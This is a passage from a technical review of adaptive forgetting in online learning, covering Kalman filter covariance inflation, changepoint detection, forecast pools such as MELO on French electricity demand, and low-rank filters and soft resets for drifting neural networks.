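**q = (D − r)K(2 − K) − K²r.**

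In the running example, K = 0.095 and D = 1.105, which gives back q = 0.01.

D is a noisy average. Direct calculation gives it a standard error of 0.16 after 100 readings. The resulting standard error in q is 0.028, almost three times the true value, and the estimate of q is negative more than a third of the time. Reducing the error in q to 0.005 takes about 3,200 readings. An estimate that also uses the correlation between successive innovations is more precise, but even the most efficient one has a standard error of about 0.04 in the gain after 100 readings. Recent readings can therefore give little more than the order of magnitude of the recent drift rate. This imprecision does limited harm, because a q that is four times too high or too low raises the error variance by only about 30 percent.

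A large innovation also has two possible explanations, which require opposite changes to the gain. Suppose the squared innovations in the running example start to average 2.15. If the true value now moves faster, q has risen to about 0.20 and the gain should go up to 0.36. If the sensor has become noisier, r has risen to 2 and the gain should go down to 0.07. The average squared innovation is the same in both cases, so only the autocorrelation of the innovations can distinguish them, and measuring it takes many readings.

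### Variational filters

Variational filters treat the noise variances as unknown and assign them probability distributions. After each observation, they update these distributions along with the parameters, approximating the exact posterior as closely as simple distributions allow.

*Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* compares two filters that estimate the noise from the data. VIKING, by de Vilmarest and Wintenberger, sets the state noise to e^b for every parameter and lets b follow a random walk, so the filter tracks the logarithm of the drift rate. VBAKF, by Huang and co-workers, keeps one distribution for the covariance before each update and another for the observation noise, and discounts both with a forgetting factor. With either filter, the operator must still choose a rate, but it now controls how quickly the estimated noise may change instead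 of how quickly the parameters may change.

VBAKF's gain can also get stuck at a low value, because the filter estimates the covariance partly from how far the parameters have just moved. In a calm period they hardly move, so the covariance shrinks and the next movements become even smaller. During the French lockdown, the average covariance rose by 16 percent in the most responsive of three VBAKF settings and fell slightly in the other two. The estimated observation noise meanwhile fluctuated strongly, so the filter seems to have modeled part of the break as observation noise.

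Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Variational Kalman Filtering*, write that variational filters are also sensitive to outliers, need several passes per observation, and follow fast changes in the noise only after a delay. They add that innovation matching needs a large window and can diverge. The parameters depend on the state noise, which makes the two hard to separate. VBAKF avoids this problem by estimating the whole covariance before the update. Li, Shi and colleagues instead add a variable for the parameters before the latest random step, so that the filter can estimate the step itself. Their filter first solves for the parameters, using heavy-tailed distributions for the noise, and then updates the noise variances once. It can use a window of past errors to follow noise changes with less delay. In their simulations, it converged faster and was more accurate than existing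 methods.

### Learning the shrinkage factor by gradient steps

A cheaper approach keeps one covariance and adjusts a single number. Titsias, Galashov and colleagues (2024), in *Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data*, use the variance-preserving form of shrinkage, in which P becomes γ²P + (1 − γ²)V for a prior variance V. At γ = 1 the filter forgets nothing, and at γ = 0 it returns to the prior. They write γ as e^(−δ/2), with δ at least zero, and after each outcome they take one gradient step that would have made this outcome more probable:

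**δ ← δ + ρ · ∂/∂δ log p(y | past data),**

where ρ is a learning rate. The ordinary Kalman update then follows with the new γ.

The derivative is easy to work out for one parameter if the filter inflates the covariance but leaves the estimate in place, as Titsias and colleagues do in their first test. Let u be the innovation and S its predicted variance, V + r − γ²(V − P). The derivative is

½ · γ²(V − P)/S · (u²/S − 1).

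The last factor is the variance ratio minus one, so the rule is a form of innovation matching that acts on one observation at a time. It increases forgetting when the squared innovation is larger than predicted and reduces it when the squared innovation is smaller.

With V = 1, r = 1 and γ² = 0.99, the steady-state P is 0.091, S is 1.1 and the derivative is 0.41 × (u²/1.1 − 1). An innovation of 3 then raises δ by 2.9ρ, while an innovation of 0 lowers it by 0.41ρ. If ρ is 0.01, the innovation of 3 lowers γ² from 0.99 to 0.96 and raises the gain from 0.09 to 0.11. If ρ is 1, γ² falls to 0.05 and the gain rises to 0.49, which is almost a full reset. In a well-tuned filter, an innovation this large occurs by chance about once in 240 readings, so ρ has to be small enough that one of them barely changes γ² and large enough that several lower it substantially.

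Titsias and colleagues first tested their filter on a series of 3,058 readings whose mean jumps seven times. The learned γ fell at the jumps and occasionally at outliers in between, and the filter predicted far better than one with γ fixed at 1. The settings help explain why γ rarely fell between jumps. The filter assumed an observation noise of 0.05, five times the true 0.01, so ordinary innovations were always smaller than predicted and drove δ to zero. This provides a useful safety margin but makes the filter overstate its uncertainty. The prior variance was 0.01, so even a complete reset gives a gain of only 0.17.

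For classification, each class has its own weight vector on a neural network's features, and all classes share one covariance. The Kalman update treats the label as a set of zeros and ones with Gaussian noise. To learn γ, the method converts the class scores into probabilities by averaging over 50 random draws from the filter's distribution, then takes the gradient of the log probability of the correct class.

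Titsias and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. In one stream the images were shuffled, so the data did not drift. In the other, ten groups of ten classes arrived one after another, and the learner was not told when a new group began. The table gives the percentage of images that the learner classified correctly before training on them.

| Stream and network | No forgetting (γ = 1) | Fixed γ = 0.999 | Learned γ |
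|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, random fixed network | 11.6 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| Shuffled, network also trained | 17.2 | 16.2 | 17.3 |
| Shuffled, network trained with replay of old images | 19.5 | 18.8 | 19.8 |
| Ten groups, random fixed network | 13.7 | 31.9 | 33.3 |
| Ten groups, network also trained | 47.4 | 53.0 | 53.5 |
| Ten groups, network trained with replay | 52.6 | 56.5 | 57.1 |

Most of the gain on the drifting stream comes from having any forgetting. Learning γ adds only 0.5 to 1.4 points over the fixed value, and the reported uncertainties there are mostly about one point. A stronger reason to learn γ is that it came close to the best result in every row, including on the shuffled stream, where a fixed γ of 0.999 did up to 2.5 points worse. An operator who doesn't know whether the data will drift can learn γ and get most of the benefit either way. Without replay, ordinary online gradient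 descent reached 16.3 percent on the shuffled stream and 49.5 percent on the drifting one.

A larger test used CLOC, a set of about 37 million photographs in the order people took them. The learner predicts which of 713 regions each photograph comes from. The learned γ always beat the fixed values that Titsias and colleagues tried. When the network started from scratch, the filter matched gradient descent with replay although it stored no old images. When the network started from pretrained weights, the filter did clearly better than the other methods. The filter also beat a version that has a learned rate but forgets by taking a weighted geometric mean of the current distribution and the prior, which Titsias and colleagues credit to Kulhavý and Zarrop, among others. That rule has to invert the covariance matrix at each step, so its computation grows with the cube of the number of features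 rather than the square.

The method still has settings to tune. Titsias and colleagues searched over four learning rates for γ and four starting values. They also had to decide whether to forget after every image or once per batch, and the better choice differed between data sets.

### Keeping a belief about the last change

Gradient steps change the rate of forgetting gradually, even if the data changed all at once. Changepoint methods instead assume that the data come in segments with constant parameters, and they estimate how long ago the current segment began. The standard version is Bayesian online changepoint detection, which Adams and MacKay published in 2007. It maintains a probability for every possible run length ℓ, the number of readings since the last change, and assumes that a change occurs with a fixed probability κ at each step. Each new reading sets off four steps:

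1. For every run length, compute how probable the reading is according to an estimate that uses only the last ℓ readings.
2. Multiply the run length's old probability by this value and by 1 − κ. The result belongs to run length ℓ + 1.
3. Compute how probable the reading is under the prior alone and multiply by κ. The result belongs to run length 0, a change just now.
4. Rescale all the values so that they sum to one, and forecast with the average of the separate estimates, weighted by these probabilities.

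The number of run lengths grows by one at each step, so in practice the learner keeps only the most probable ones.

A changepoint filter recovers faster from larger jumps, which no filter with a fixed gain can do. Suppose r = 1, κ = 0.01, the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the learner has averaged 100 readings around 0. If the true value then jumps to 1, direct calculation gives typical odds of a change at that moment, against no change, of about 0.3 after ten readings and 9 after twenty. The inflated filter of the running example, which doesn't need to detect the change, has removed 86 percent of the error after twenty readings. If the true value jumps to 3 instead, the odds are about 3 after two readings and 120 after three.

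Keeping several hypotheses also lets the learner revise its estimate of whether a change has occurred. After one isolated reading of 4, the odds of a change rise to 0.36. If the next reading is 0, they fall to 0.08, and the learner still has the estimate based on the first 100 readings. A filter that resets at the first large innovation would already have discarded that estimate.

### Placing the methods in one framework

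*A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) shows that many of these methods share a structure, called BONE. A method in this framework is defined by five choices: a prediction model, a hidden variable that describes the change, a rule that turns the old estimate and covariance into a new starting point for each value of that variable, an algorithm that updates the parameters, and an algorithm that weights the values of the hidden variable. Covariance inflation is one such rule for setting the starting point. The table shows where the main methods fit in this framework.

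| Method | Hidden variable | Starting point for the next update | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inflation | None | P + Q every time | None |
| Learned shrinkage (Titsias and colleagues) | A number between 0 and 1, used as γ | Estimate and covariance move toward the prior | One value, by gradient steps |
| Changepoint detection (Adams and MacKay) | Run length | Unchanged, or reset to the prior | Bayes' rule over run lengths |
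| Bank of filters | Which filter applies | Each filter inflates in its own way | Bayes' rule or past loss |

VIKING falls outside the framework, because it doesn't separate the model of the change from the model of the parameters.

Entries in the table can be combined, and Duran-Martin and colleagues propose a combination that handles both gradual and sudden change. Their method considers only two cases, that the current run continues or that it has just ended, and computes the probability c that the run continues. If c is above a threshold, the filter uses c as the shrinkage factor. Otherwise it resets to the prior.

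The rule inflates the covariance mildly in calm periods and more as the surprise grows. In the running example, with V = 1, κ = 0.01, a threshold of 0.5, a covariance of 0.095 and an estimate equal to the prior mean, the formulas give c = 0.993 for an innovation of 0. This raises the covariance by 0.013, close to the 0.01 that the fixed filter adds. An innovation of 4 gives c = 0.83 and a gain of 0.27. An innovation of 5 gives c = 0.43, which is below the threshold, so the filter resets and the gain is 0.5.

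Duran-Martin and colleagues compared four methods on hour-ahead electricity demand, a series of 31,912 observations that includes the start of the COVID pandemic. The prediction model was a neural network with two hidden layers of four units each. They tuned every method on roughly the first 300 hours and ran it on the rest. After a structural break around March 7, 2020, fixed additive inflation and the combined rule adapted fastest and kept a low error. Plain resetting and learned shrinkage did worse.

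A constant Q kept up with the best adaptive rule, which suggests that adaptation does not always help. The setup probably narrowed the differences, though. Before filtering, Duran-Martin and colleagues divided out recent levels and scales using moving averages with a 20-hour half-life, which already removes much of the drift. Changepoint methods also need an estimate of how often breaks occur, and thirteen days of tuning data provide little evidence about that.

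### Running several memory lengths in parallel

The third strategy runs a set of filters with fixed rates and combines their forecasts, without estimating a rate. An early version, the interacting multiple-model filter of Blom and Bar-Shalom (1988), runs several Kalman filters with different values of q. It weights each filter by the probability it assigned to the recent data, allows for switches between the values of q at each step, and mixes the filters' estimates into one.

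*Hedging Memory Horizons* proposes a version called MELO that weights by realized loss and doesn't mix the filters' estimates. Its filters use the forecasts of a set of existing models, the base models, as features. Each filter has its own forgetting factor and learns weights for these forecasts and a constant term. A filter can correct an error that all the base models share, such as forecasting too high after a sudden drop in demand, which no weighted average of their forecasts can do. The base forecasts stay in the pool as a fallback.

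A rule called MLpol then combines everything in the pool. Let ŷ be the combined forecast, y the outcome and ŷ_j the forecast of member j. After each outcome, member j's running score changes by

**2(ŷ − y)(ŷ − ŷ_j),**

and its next weight is proportional to its score if the score is positive, and zero otherwise. If no score is positive, all members get equal weight. Suppose the combined forecast was 50 and the outcome 46. A member that forecast 47 gains 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 points, and one that forecast 52 loses 16. A member gains points when a move toward its forecast would have brought the combination closer to the outcome. The rule has no learning rate to tune.

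With N members in the pool and L as the path length, the combined forecast satisfies

**total loss ≤ min{best base model, moving comparator + min over h of (C₁dT/h + C₂hL)} + C₃√(NT).**

The term in the inner minimum is the bound for a single memory length h, so the guarantee covers whichever length in the set suits the stream best, even though that length isn't known in advance. The last term is the amount added to the bound for not knowing it.

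The combined forecast is the weighted average of the members' forecasts, so the weighted average of the score changes is zero at every step. Because the weights are proportional to the positive scores, the sum of the squared positive scores therefore grows by no more than the sum of the squared changes, which is at most a constant times N per step. After T steps, no score can exceed a constant times √(NT). A member's score is at least as large as the loss the combination would have saved by following that member, so the saving has the same limit.

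The extra loss per observation from having to learn the rate of forgetting falls like 1/√T. It grows slowly with the number of filters, N, and a finer grid adds less loss than one would expect from N alone because neighboring filters make similar forecasts. The proof makes the same assumptions as the single-memory bound and leaves out the small covariance inflation that the actual filters use.

### The test on French electricity demand

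The task was to predict average French demand one day ahead. Seven base models, including linear regression, decision trees and neural networks, were trained on data from 2012 to 2018 and were not updated afterward. The test ran for 746 days from January 1, 2019, and included the first lockdown. MELO used 16 filters, 15 with memory lengths from 20 to 5,000 days and one without forgetting, and received no information about the lockdown. The three adaptive Kalman filters used the same base models and weighting rule as MELO, and all four methods were tuned on 2018 data. The table gives the root-mean-square error in megawatts.

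| Method | Before lockdown (441 days) | Lockdown (56 days) | After (249 days) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELO | 623.1 | 1086.1 | 579.3 | 655.8 |
| VIKING | 634.0 | 1185.3 | 599.7 | 680.5 |
| Interacting multiple models | 636.5 | 1276.7 | 648.6 | 708.7 |
| VBAKF | 665.1 | 1227.4 | 665.4 | 722.8 |
| Best single forgetting factor, in hindsight | 657.9 | 1168.3 | 585.4 | 687.5 |
| Best factor for each period, in hindsight | 656.2 | 998.8 | 573.6 | 662.8 |
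| Base models only, same weighting rule | 690.5 | 2452.7 | 907.0 | 1004.0 |

MELO's overall error was 35 percent below that of the base models alone, and lower than that of all three adaptive filters. Resampling the test days in blocks puts its advantage over VIKING, the next-best method, between 2 and 51 megawatts. During the lockdown, the weighting rule gave 88 percent of the weight to the filters, half of it to those with memories under 100 days. The weights shifted quickly even though the scores add up from the first day and never fade. This is probably because the squared error of the base-only combination was about 13 times as large during the lockdown as before it, so a few days outweighed months of earlier scores. A milder change would shift the weights much more slowly.

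The adaptive filters did detect the break. In the multiple-model filter, the probability of a middle value of q rose from 20 percent on March 14 to 53 percent on March 17. But this filter combines its forecasts into one, and the paper suggests that this left the weighting rule with too few forecasts to choose from. For VIKING, the most responsive of three settings got 9 percent of the weight during the lockdown and the most cautious got 40 percent, which suggests that the extra responsiveness mostly added noise.

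### How far the result carries

Most of the improvement in this test comes from correcting the frozen models at all. The best single filter would have lowered the error from 1004.0 to 687.5 megawatts, which is 91 percent of MELO's gain. The remaining 32 megawatts are within the resampling noise, although MELO was reliably ahead of that filter before and during the lockdown. Nobody could have picked the best filter in advance, but a poor choice would have added little error. The worst of the 15 filters that forget had an error of 751.4 megawatts, 9 percent above the best. Regularly retrained base models would need less correction.

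The paper calls its best memory lengths, about 1,000 days before the lockdown, 44 during it and 3,400 after it, nominal. They leave out a tiny constant, of the order of 10⁻⁸ × (1 − λ), that each filter with forgetting also adds to its variances at each step. The filter without forgetting adds nothing. By their forgetting factors alone, this filter and the one with a nominal memory of 5,000 days should be nearly identical, because with λ = 0.9998 even the oldest reading keeps 86 percent of its weight after 746 days. Yet their errors were 1163.2 and 729.5, so the added constant must explain most of the difference. It can have such a large effect because the forecasts seem to enter the filter in megawatts. For a single forecast near 50,000, the scalar formula turns the constant at λ = 0.9997 into a memory of about 12 days. The nominal lengths show that the lockdown called for much faster forgetting,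 but an operator shouldn't copy the numbers.

MELO gained almost nothing on two other data sets. Its error was 0.30 percent below that of the base models alone on weather prediction and 0.24 percent below on food-delivery times. The base models there made nearly the same errors, with average correlations of 0.97 and 0.98, compared with 0.43 for the French models. Reweighting forecasts adds little if they are all wrong in the same way. *Hedging Memory Horizons* suggests measuring this correlation before deployment and expecting little gain if it is above 0.95 and possibly a large gain if it is below 0.7, but three data sets are not much evidence for such a rule.

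### What favors each strategy

Estimating the rate suits drift whose speed changes slowly, since the estimate needs hundreds of observations to become reliable. It also takes the least computation and memory for large models. The method of Titsias and colleagues adds one number to a single covariance, whereas a pool of 16 filters needs 16 covariances. This difference can determine the choice of method when there are thousands of features, but it hardly matters with eight parameters, where MELO processed the whole test period in under ten seconds on a desktop computer.

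Changepoint methods work best when changes are rare, complete and large compared with the noise, as when a factory replaces a machine. They need a good prior to reset to and a reasonable guess at how often changes occur. They work poorly on gradual drift, because it has no single moment at which to reset.

A pool of filters with different memory lengths is the safest choice when the operator doesn't know what kind of change to expect, outcomes arrive promptly and the model is small enough to run many times. The pool can also include the other methods, because the weighting rule only needs forecasts. An operator could add a filter with a learned γ and one that resets, and weight them according to their losses.

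All three strategies learn faster after a large innovation. Some filters instead treat it as a sign of a bad reading and learn more slowly, and an adversary who supplies readings can exploit either response. It's worth running the best fixed setting alongside any of the three strategies and comparing their one-step-ahead losses, since the fixed setting did as well as anything else in the test by Duran-Martin and colleagues.

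## Forgetting in neural networks

The filters described so far store a covariance matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters. A neural network with 10 million parameters, like a weather model with 10 million variables, would need 10¹⁴ entries, or 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Each observation changes every entry, so even an update that avoids inverting the matrix takes more than 10¹⁴ multiplications, and one that inverts it takes around 10²¹.

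The full filter is practical for very small networks. Chang and colleagues ran it on eight small regression data sets, with networks of 301 to 901 parameters. On every data set, it was faster than their low-rank approximation and its test error was at least as low. The methods of the earlier sections apply to networks of this size with little change. Larger networks need a method that approximates the covariance or does without it.

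### A constant learning rate already forgets

Most people train neural networks by gradient descent, which has no covariance. After each observation, it moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and a learning rate sets the size of the step. Ollivier proves an exact link between the Kalman filter and the natural gradient, a version of gradient descent that multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix J. This matrix measures how much an average observation reveals about each combination of parameters. The link takes three steps:

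1. Without state noise, observation t adds its information, A_t, to the inverse covariance, so P_t⁻¹ = P_{t−1}⁻¹ + A_t.
2. Define J_t as P_t⁻¹/(t + 1), which is the average information per observation if the prior counts as one observation. Dividing the first equation by t + 1 gives J_t = [t/(t + 1)] J_{t−1} + A_t/(t + 1), a running average.
3. The Kalman update moves the parameters by P_t times the gradient. Since P_t equals J_t⁻¹/(t + 1), this is a natural-gradient step with learning rate 1/(t + 1).

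The two methods give the same parameters at every step, including for nonlinear models if the filter is an extended Kalman filter. With a forgetting factor λ, the learning rate is 1/S_t instead of 1/(t + 1), where S_t = λS_{t−1} + 1 is the total weight of the observations. This rate settles at 1 − λ instead of falling to zero, so a constant learning rate of 0.01 corresponds to λ = 0.99 and a memory of 100 observations. A learning rate that falls like 1/√t gives a memory that grows like √t, so after 10,000 observations the estimate is based on roughly the last 100.

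Plain gradient descent also forgets. In the running example, a gradient step on ½(y − m)² with learning rate 0.095 changes m to m + 0.095(y − m), the same update the inflated filter makes in its steady state. With several features, the memory length of each weight depends on the scale of its feature. If a feature has a mean square of s and the others don't interfere, a learning rate of α gives its weight a memory of about 1/(αs) observations. With α = 0.095, that is 10.5 observations for s = 1 and about 1,050 for s = 0.01. A single forgetting factor would give both weights a memory of 10.5 observations.

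A network trained at a constant learning rate already forgets, so adding covariance inflation changes how it forgets and in which directions. If an online learner instead uses a decaying learning rate, as in ordinary training, it gradually stops forgetting.

Weight decay pulls the parameters slightly toward a fixed value at each step. Ollivier shows that it also arises in the filter when older data gradually lose weight but the prior keeps the weight of a fixed number of observations. The same derivation adds a multiple of the prior's inverse covariance to J, which many practitioners already do to keep the matrix inversion stable. It also suggests updating J at the same rate as the parameters, which Ollivier treats as a starting point because J has far more entries than the gradient and may need a longer memory.

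### Keeping only the diagonal

The approximation that uses the least memory stores one variance per weight, which takes 40 megabytes for 10 million weights. Inflation then applies the scalar rule to each weight separately, replacing each variance v with γ²v + q or v/λ. The filter loses the covariances between weights, so it cannot represent that an observation may constrain only a combination of weights.

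Suppose two features always equal 1, both weights start with a variance of 1, and r = 1. After 100 observations without forgetting, the full filter gives the sum of the weights a variance of 0.01 and their difference a variance of 2, because the data provide no information about the difference. A diagonal filter that adds each observation's information to each weight separately gives both the sum and the difference a variance of 0.02. If the next observation depends only on the difference, the full filter corrects 67 percent of the error and the diagonal filter corrects 2 percent.

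The diagonal filter also reacts too strongly in the direction it observes often. With 100 features that all equal 1 and λ = 0.905, the full filter moves its prediction by 9.5 percent of each innovation, as λ implies. The diagonal filter moves its prediction by 91 percent, because each of the 100 weights makes a correction that would suit a single weight. Its prediction therefore has a memory of about one observation instead of 10.5.

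Another diagonal filter, the fully decoupled extended Kalman filter, keeps the correct variance of each weight after the update. In this example its variances keep growing (wind-up), because each observation reduces a weight's variance by less than 1 percent, while dividing by 0.905 raises it by 10.5 percent.

In a real network the derivatives are neither equal nor perfectly aligned, so the distortion is smaller. But the relation between λ and memory length no longer holds, and λ can only be chosen using the one-step-ahead loss. If the operator reduces forgetting to stabilize the shared direction, the filter learns even more slowly in the others. This may partly explain why Chang and colleagues found both diagonal filters among the slowest learners in their image tests.

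### LO-FI: a diagonal plus a few directions

LO-FI, the method that Chang and colleagues propose, stores the inverse covariance as a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank matrix,

**P⁻¹ = D + WWᵀ,**

where W has one row per parameter and only k columns. Each column is a direction in which the data have provided a lot of evidence. With k = 10 and 10 million parameters, D and W together take 440 megabytes. Before each observation, LO-FI applies shrinkage and state noise in three steps:

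1. Multiply the estimate by γ.
2. Replace each diagonal entry D with D′ = 1/(γ²/D + q). This is the scalar rule, since 1/D is a variance.
3. Replace W with W′ = γD′D⁻¹WA, where A is a k × k matrix with AAᵀ = (I + qWᵀD′D⁻¹W)⁻¹.

The new D′ + W′W′ᵀ is exactly the inverse of γ²P + qI, so the forgetting step adds no approximation error. The number of operations grows with the number of parameters times k², and is about a billion for 10 million parameters and k = 10.

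Step 3 removes more evidence from directions that have more of it. With γ² = 0.99, q = 0.01 and every entry of D equal to 1, D stays at 1. Applying the step once reduces evidence worth 10 readings to 9, 100 readings to 49.5, and 1,000 readings to 90. No variance can exceed 1 with these settings, so windup cannot occur.

LO-FI makes its approximation when an observation arrives. It divides the derivatives of the prediction by the standard deviation of the observation noise and adds them to W as new columns. It then keeps the k strongest directions in the enlarged matrix and adds the squared entries of the rest to D, which keeps the diagonal of P⁻¹ exact.

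When LO-FI drops a column, it adds the column's squared entries to the diagonal, which preserves the amount of evidence but not its direction. For example, a column with entries 1 and 1 holds 2 units of evidence about the sum of two weights and none about their difference (both scaled to unit length). Replacing it with its squared entries gives 1 unit about each. The learner becomes too certain about the difference and not certain enough about the sum. This is a smaller version of the diagonal filter's error. A higher rank reduces it.

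### LO-FI on drifting images

Chang and colleagues tested LO-FI on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The network had two hidden layers of 500 units each and 648,010 parameters in total. They compared LO-FI at rank 10 with both diagonal filters, online gradient descent, and gradient descent with replay, which also trains on a buffer of the ten most recent examples. On the drifting streams, they tuned the settings on the one-step-ahead loss and gave the learners no signal when the data changed.

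The first stream switched to a new random rearrangement of the pixels after every 300 images, with ten arrangements in all. Chang and colleagues measured the error on 500 test images with the current arrangement and repeated the test with 20 random initializations. LO-FI adapted fastest after each change and had the lowest error. Its performance improved with rank up to about 10 and then levelled off. They present the results as curves and don't state the size of LO-FI's lead.

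In the second stream, the rotation angle of 2,000 images wandered slowly around 45 degrees, and LO-FI again did best. The drift was mild, though. With the parameters that Chang and colleagues give, the angle has a standard deviation of only about 3.4 degrees once it has settled, less than the 5 degrees of random rotation they added to the test images. LO-FI also led in versions of both tests where the network predicted the rotation angle instead of the class.

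In a smaller test, a network with 50 hidden units learned a curve that changed every 250 observations. The full filter adapted fastest, followed by LO-FI, while gradient descent and the diagonal filters took longer. Most of the methods reached a good fit given enough observations after a change. The better covariance mainly reduces the number of observations needed to adapt, so it helps most when the next change comes before a simpler method has caught up.

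All these streams test γ and q, not the three inflation rules derived separately by Chang and colleagues, who judge that those rules make little difference. The table gives the results behind that judgment, as the percentage of test images that LO-FI misclassified after 500 training images. The network was convolutional, a type designed for images.

| Rank | No inflation | Bayesian | Hybrid | Simple |
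|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 40.1 | 40.6 | 40.6 |
| 5 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| 10 | 30.8 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 30.6 |
| 20 | 28.7 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 32.3 |
| 50 | 28.6 | 28.4 | 29.1 | 28.4 |

The standard errors are 0.6 to 2.0 points, so most of the differences could be chance. At rank 20, inflation raised the error by 2.4 to 4.0 points, which is probably more than chance. This table is described in the paper's appendix as a regression benchmark, but it contains results for Fashion-MNIST images without drift. Without drift, the most one could expect from inflation is that it doesn't raise the error.

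### A full matrix for the last layer

The last layer of a network is usually a linear function of the features that the hidden layers produce, so the Kalman update is exact there for a regression model with fixed features. The filter of Titsias and colleagues therefore covers only the last layer, and gradient descent trains the rest. *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) extends the filter to the whole network. Its method, HiLoFi, keeps a full covariance for the last layer and a low-rank one for the hidden layers, and ignores the covariances between the two groups of weights.

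The amount of computation depends heavily on the number of outputs. In the network of 648,010 parameters above, the last layer has 5,010 parameters because each of the ten classes has its own weights. Its full matrix takes only 100 megabytes, but the paper's formula implies about 10¹¹ operations per observation, several hundred times as many as the hidden layers need at rank 10. With a single output, the last layer would have 501 parameters and need about 10⁸ operations, somewhat more than the hidden layers. For large last layers, a variant called LoLoFi uses a low-rank approximation there as well.

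HiLoFi uses separate state noise for the last layer and the hidden layers, so they can forget at different rates. This makes sense if the features stay useful while their relation to the outcome changes. To save computation, HiLoFi includes the last layer's state noise when it computes the gain but leaves it out of the covariance it carries to the next step. The same q therefore gives less forgetting than in an ordinary Kalman filter.

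In the running example, with r = 1 and q = 0.01, the published algorithm's gain settles at 0.019 instead of 0.095, so its memory is 51 readings instead of 10.5. For small q, its gain is about 2q/r, whereas the exact filter's is about √(q/r). Raising q to 0.055 restores the gain to 0.095. With q = 0.01, the stated covariance is also too small, at 0.0098 against an actual error variance of 0.26 on the random walk. An operator who switches from an exact filter to this one should therefore retune q.

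In HiLoFi, state noise also lets the hidden layers learn in every direction. HiLoFi approximates the covariance, so a direction that it doesn't store has no variance. Without state noise, the hidden weights could move only within the few directions stored at the start. State noise adds an ordinary gradient step in every direction, with a learning rate proportional to q. LO-FI approximates the inverse covariance instead, so a direction that it doesn't store has a large variance and the network can still learn along it.

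The paper proves a bound on the error of the approximate covariance at each step. The bound is smallest when both state noises are zero, but according to the paper, setting them to zero may make the learner perform worse. A more accurate covariance is therefore not always better, since the state noise keeps the network adapting.

### Loss of plasticity and soft resets

A neural network can lose the ability to learn even when its learning rate stays high, a problem called loss of plasticity. After many changes in the data, the network either cannot reduce its training error on new data or fits the new data without generalizing from them. *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset* (Galashov, Titsias and colleagues, 2024) cites two causes from earlier work: units that stop responding and weights that grow so large that training becomes unstable.

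Covariance inflation alone doesn't repair a unit that has stopped responding. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every observation, the derivatives of the prediction with respect to its weights are zero. With a diagonal covariance, the Kalman gain for those weights is also zero, however large their variances become, so the update doesn't change them.

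One remedy is to reset the network, or parts of it, to random initial values, but a full reset discards everything the network has learned. Galashov and colleagues instead move the weights part of the way back. Their model of the drift is the variance-preserving form of shrinkage, with the initial weights as the prior mean. For each new batch of data, the basic version takes four steps:

1. Predict the outcomes with the current weights and record the result.
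2. Set γ to 1, which means no reset, and adjust it by one gradient step that makes the new outcomes more probable under randomly perturbed weights.
3. Move each weight θ to γθ + (1 − γ)θ₀, where θ₀ is its initial value.
4. Take a gradient step from there with the learning rate α[γ² + (1 − γ²)/s²], where α is the normal learning rate and s is the assumed ratio of the weight's current standard deviation to its initial one.

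The factor in step 4 is the ratio of the inflated variance to the old one, so the method applies covariance inflation to the learning rate instead of the covariance. Suppose a weight started at 0.1 and is now 0.5, with s = 0.5. If the new data lower γ to 0.9, the weight moves to 0.46 and its learning rate rises by 57 percent for that step. If the data haven't changed, γ should stay near 1 and the step is close to ordinary gradient descent.

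Galashov and colleagues tested this on long sequences of tasks that all used the same 10,000 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs). For each task, they either shuffled the pixels or gave every image a new random label. The network had four hidden layers of 256 units. Soft resets always did better than fully resetting the network at every task change, even though the full resets used the exact times of the changes. The difference was larger when each task was too short for gradient descent to learn it fully from scratch, probably because a full reset also discards what the network has learned about the images. The learned γ fell sharply at the task changes.

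Another test used 200 tasks in which 20, 40 or 60 percent of the labels were random. All the methods did about equally well when tasks were short, and the advantage of soft resets over plain gradient descent grew as tasks became longer. Resets also helped in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, on two simulated walking robots. The benefit grew as the agent trained more often on each piece of stored experience. The learned γ changed mostly in the networks that estimate future reward and hardly at all in the one that chooses actions.

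Soft resets, which learn the size of the reset, were easier to tune than fixed rules. Shrink & Perturb, a simple alternative, multiplies all weights by a constant and adds a little noise at each step. It worked with a constant of 0.9999 but did badly with 0.999 and 0.99999. Soft resets worked for any s of 0.5 or more, although the learning rate for γ still needed careful tuning.

The basic version takes about twice as much compute as gradient descent. A version that also tracks the uncertainty of each weight was the most accurate but took about 30 times as much. Only that version benefited from a separate γ for every weight. The others needed a single γ for all the weights or all the biases in a layer, which Galashov and colleagues attribute to their lack of a reliable variance for each weight.

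Random labels are an extreme test because the old labels carry no information about the new ones. Pulling the weights back helps less in a stream where the relation between inputs and outcomes changes only slightly. The method handles this case by keeping γ near 1, but it requires an extra gradient step.

### Filters against gradient descent and replay

The LO-FI experiments compare against a weak form of replay, with a buffer of ten examples. That number matches LO-FI's rank of ten, but LO-FI uses far more memory. For the network of 648,010 parameters, D and W hold about 7.1 million numbers, enough to store some 9,000 Fashion-MNIST images with their labels. A larger buffer isn't necessarily better on a drifting stream, because its older examples describe past conditions. The buffer's size determines how far back the replayed data go, so it needs tuning, as λ does.

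Replay also improves with more computation. On Energy, one of the small regression data sets, Chang and colleagues measured test errors of 2.53 for rank-10 LO-FI and 3.18 for replay after one pass over the data. After ten passes, the errors were 1.36 and 1.08, a difference within the margin of error. These data don't drift, and a learner can't make ten passes over a live stream, but it can train several times on the examples in its buffer. Replay with a well-chosen buffer and several updates per observation might reduce LO-FI's lead on the drifting images.

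Filters have a clearer advantage when the learner must also choose actions. In a contextual bandit problem, the learner picks one of several actions and receives only the reward for that one, so it needs an estimate of how uncertain its predictions are in order to explore. Chang and colleagues turned handwritten digit classification into such a problem. Over 8,000 steps, LO-FI earned more reward than gradient descent with replay when both explored at random, and much more when it used its covariance to guide exploration.

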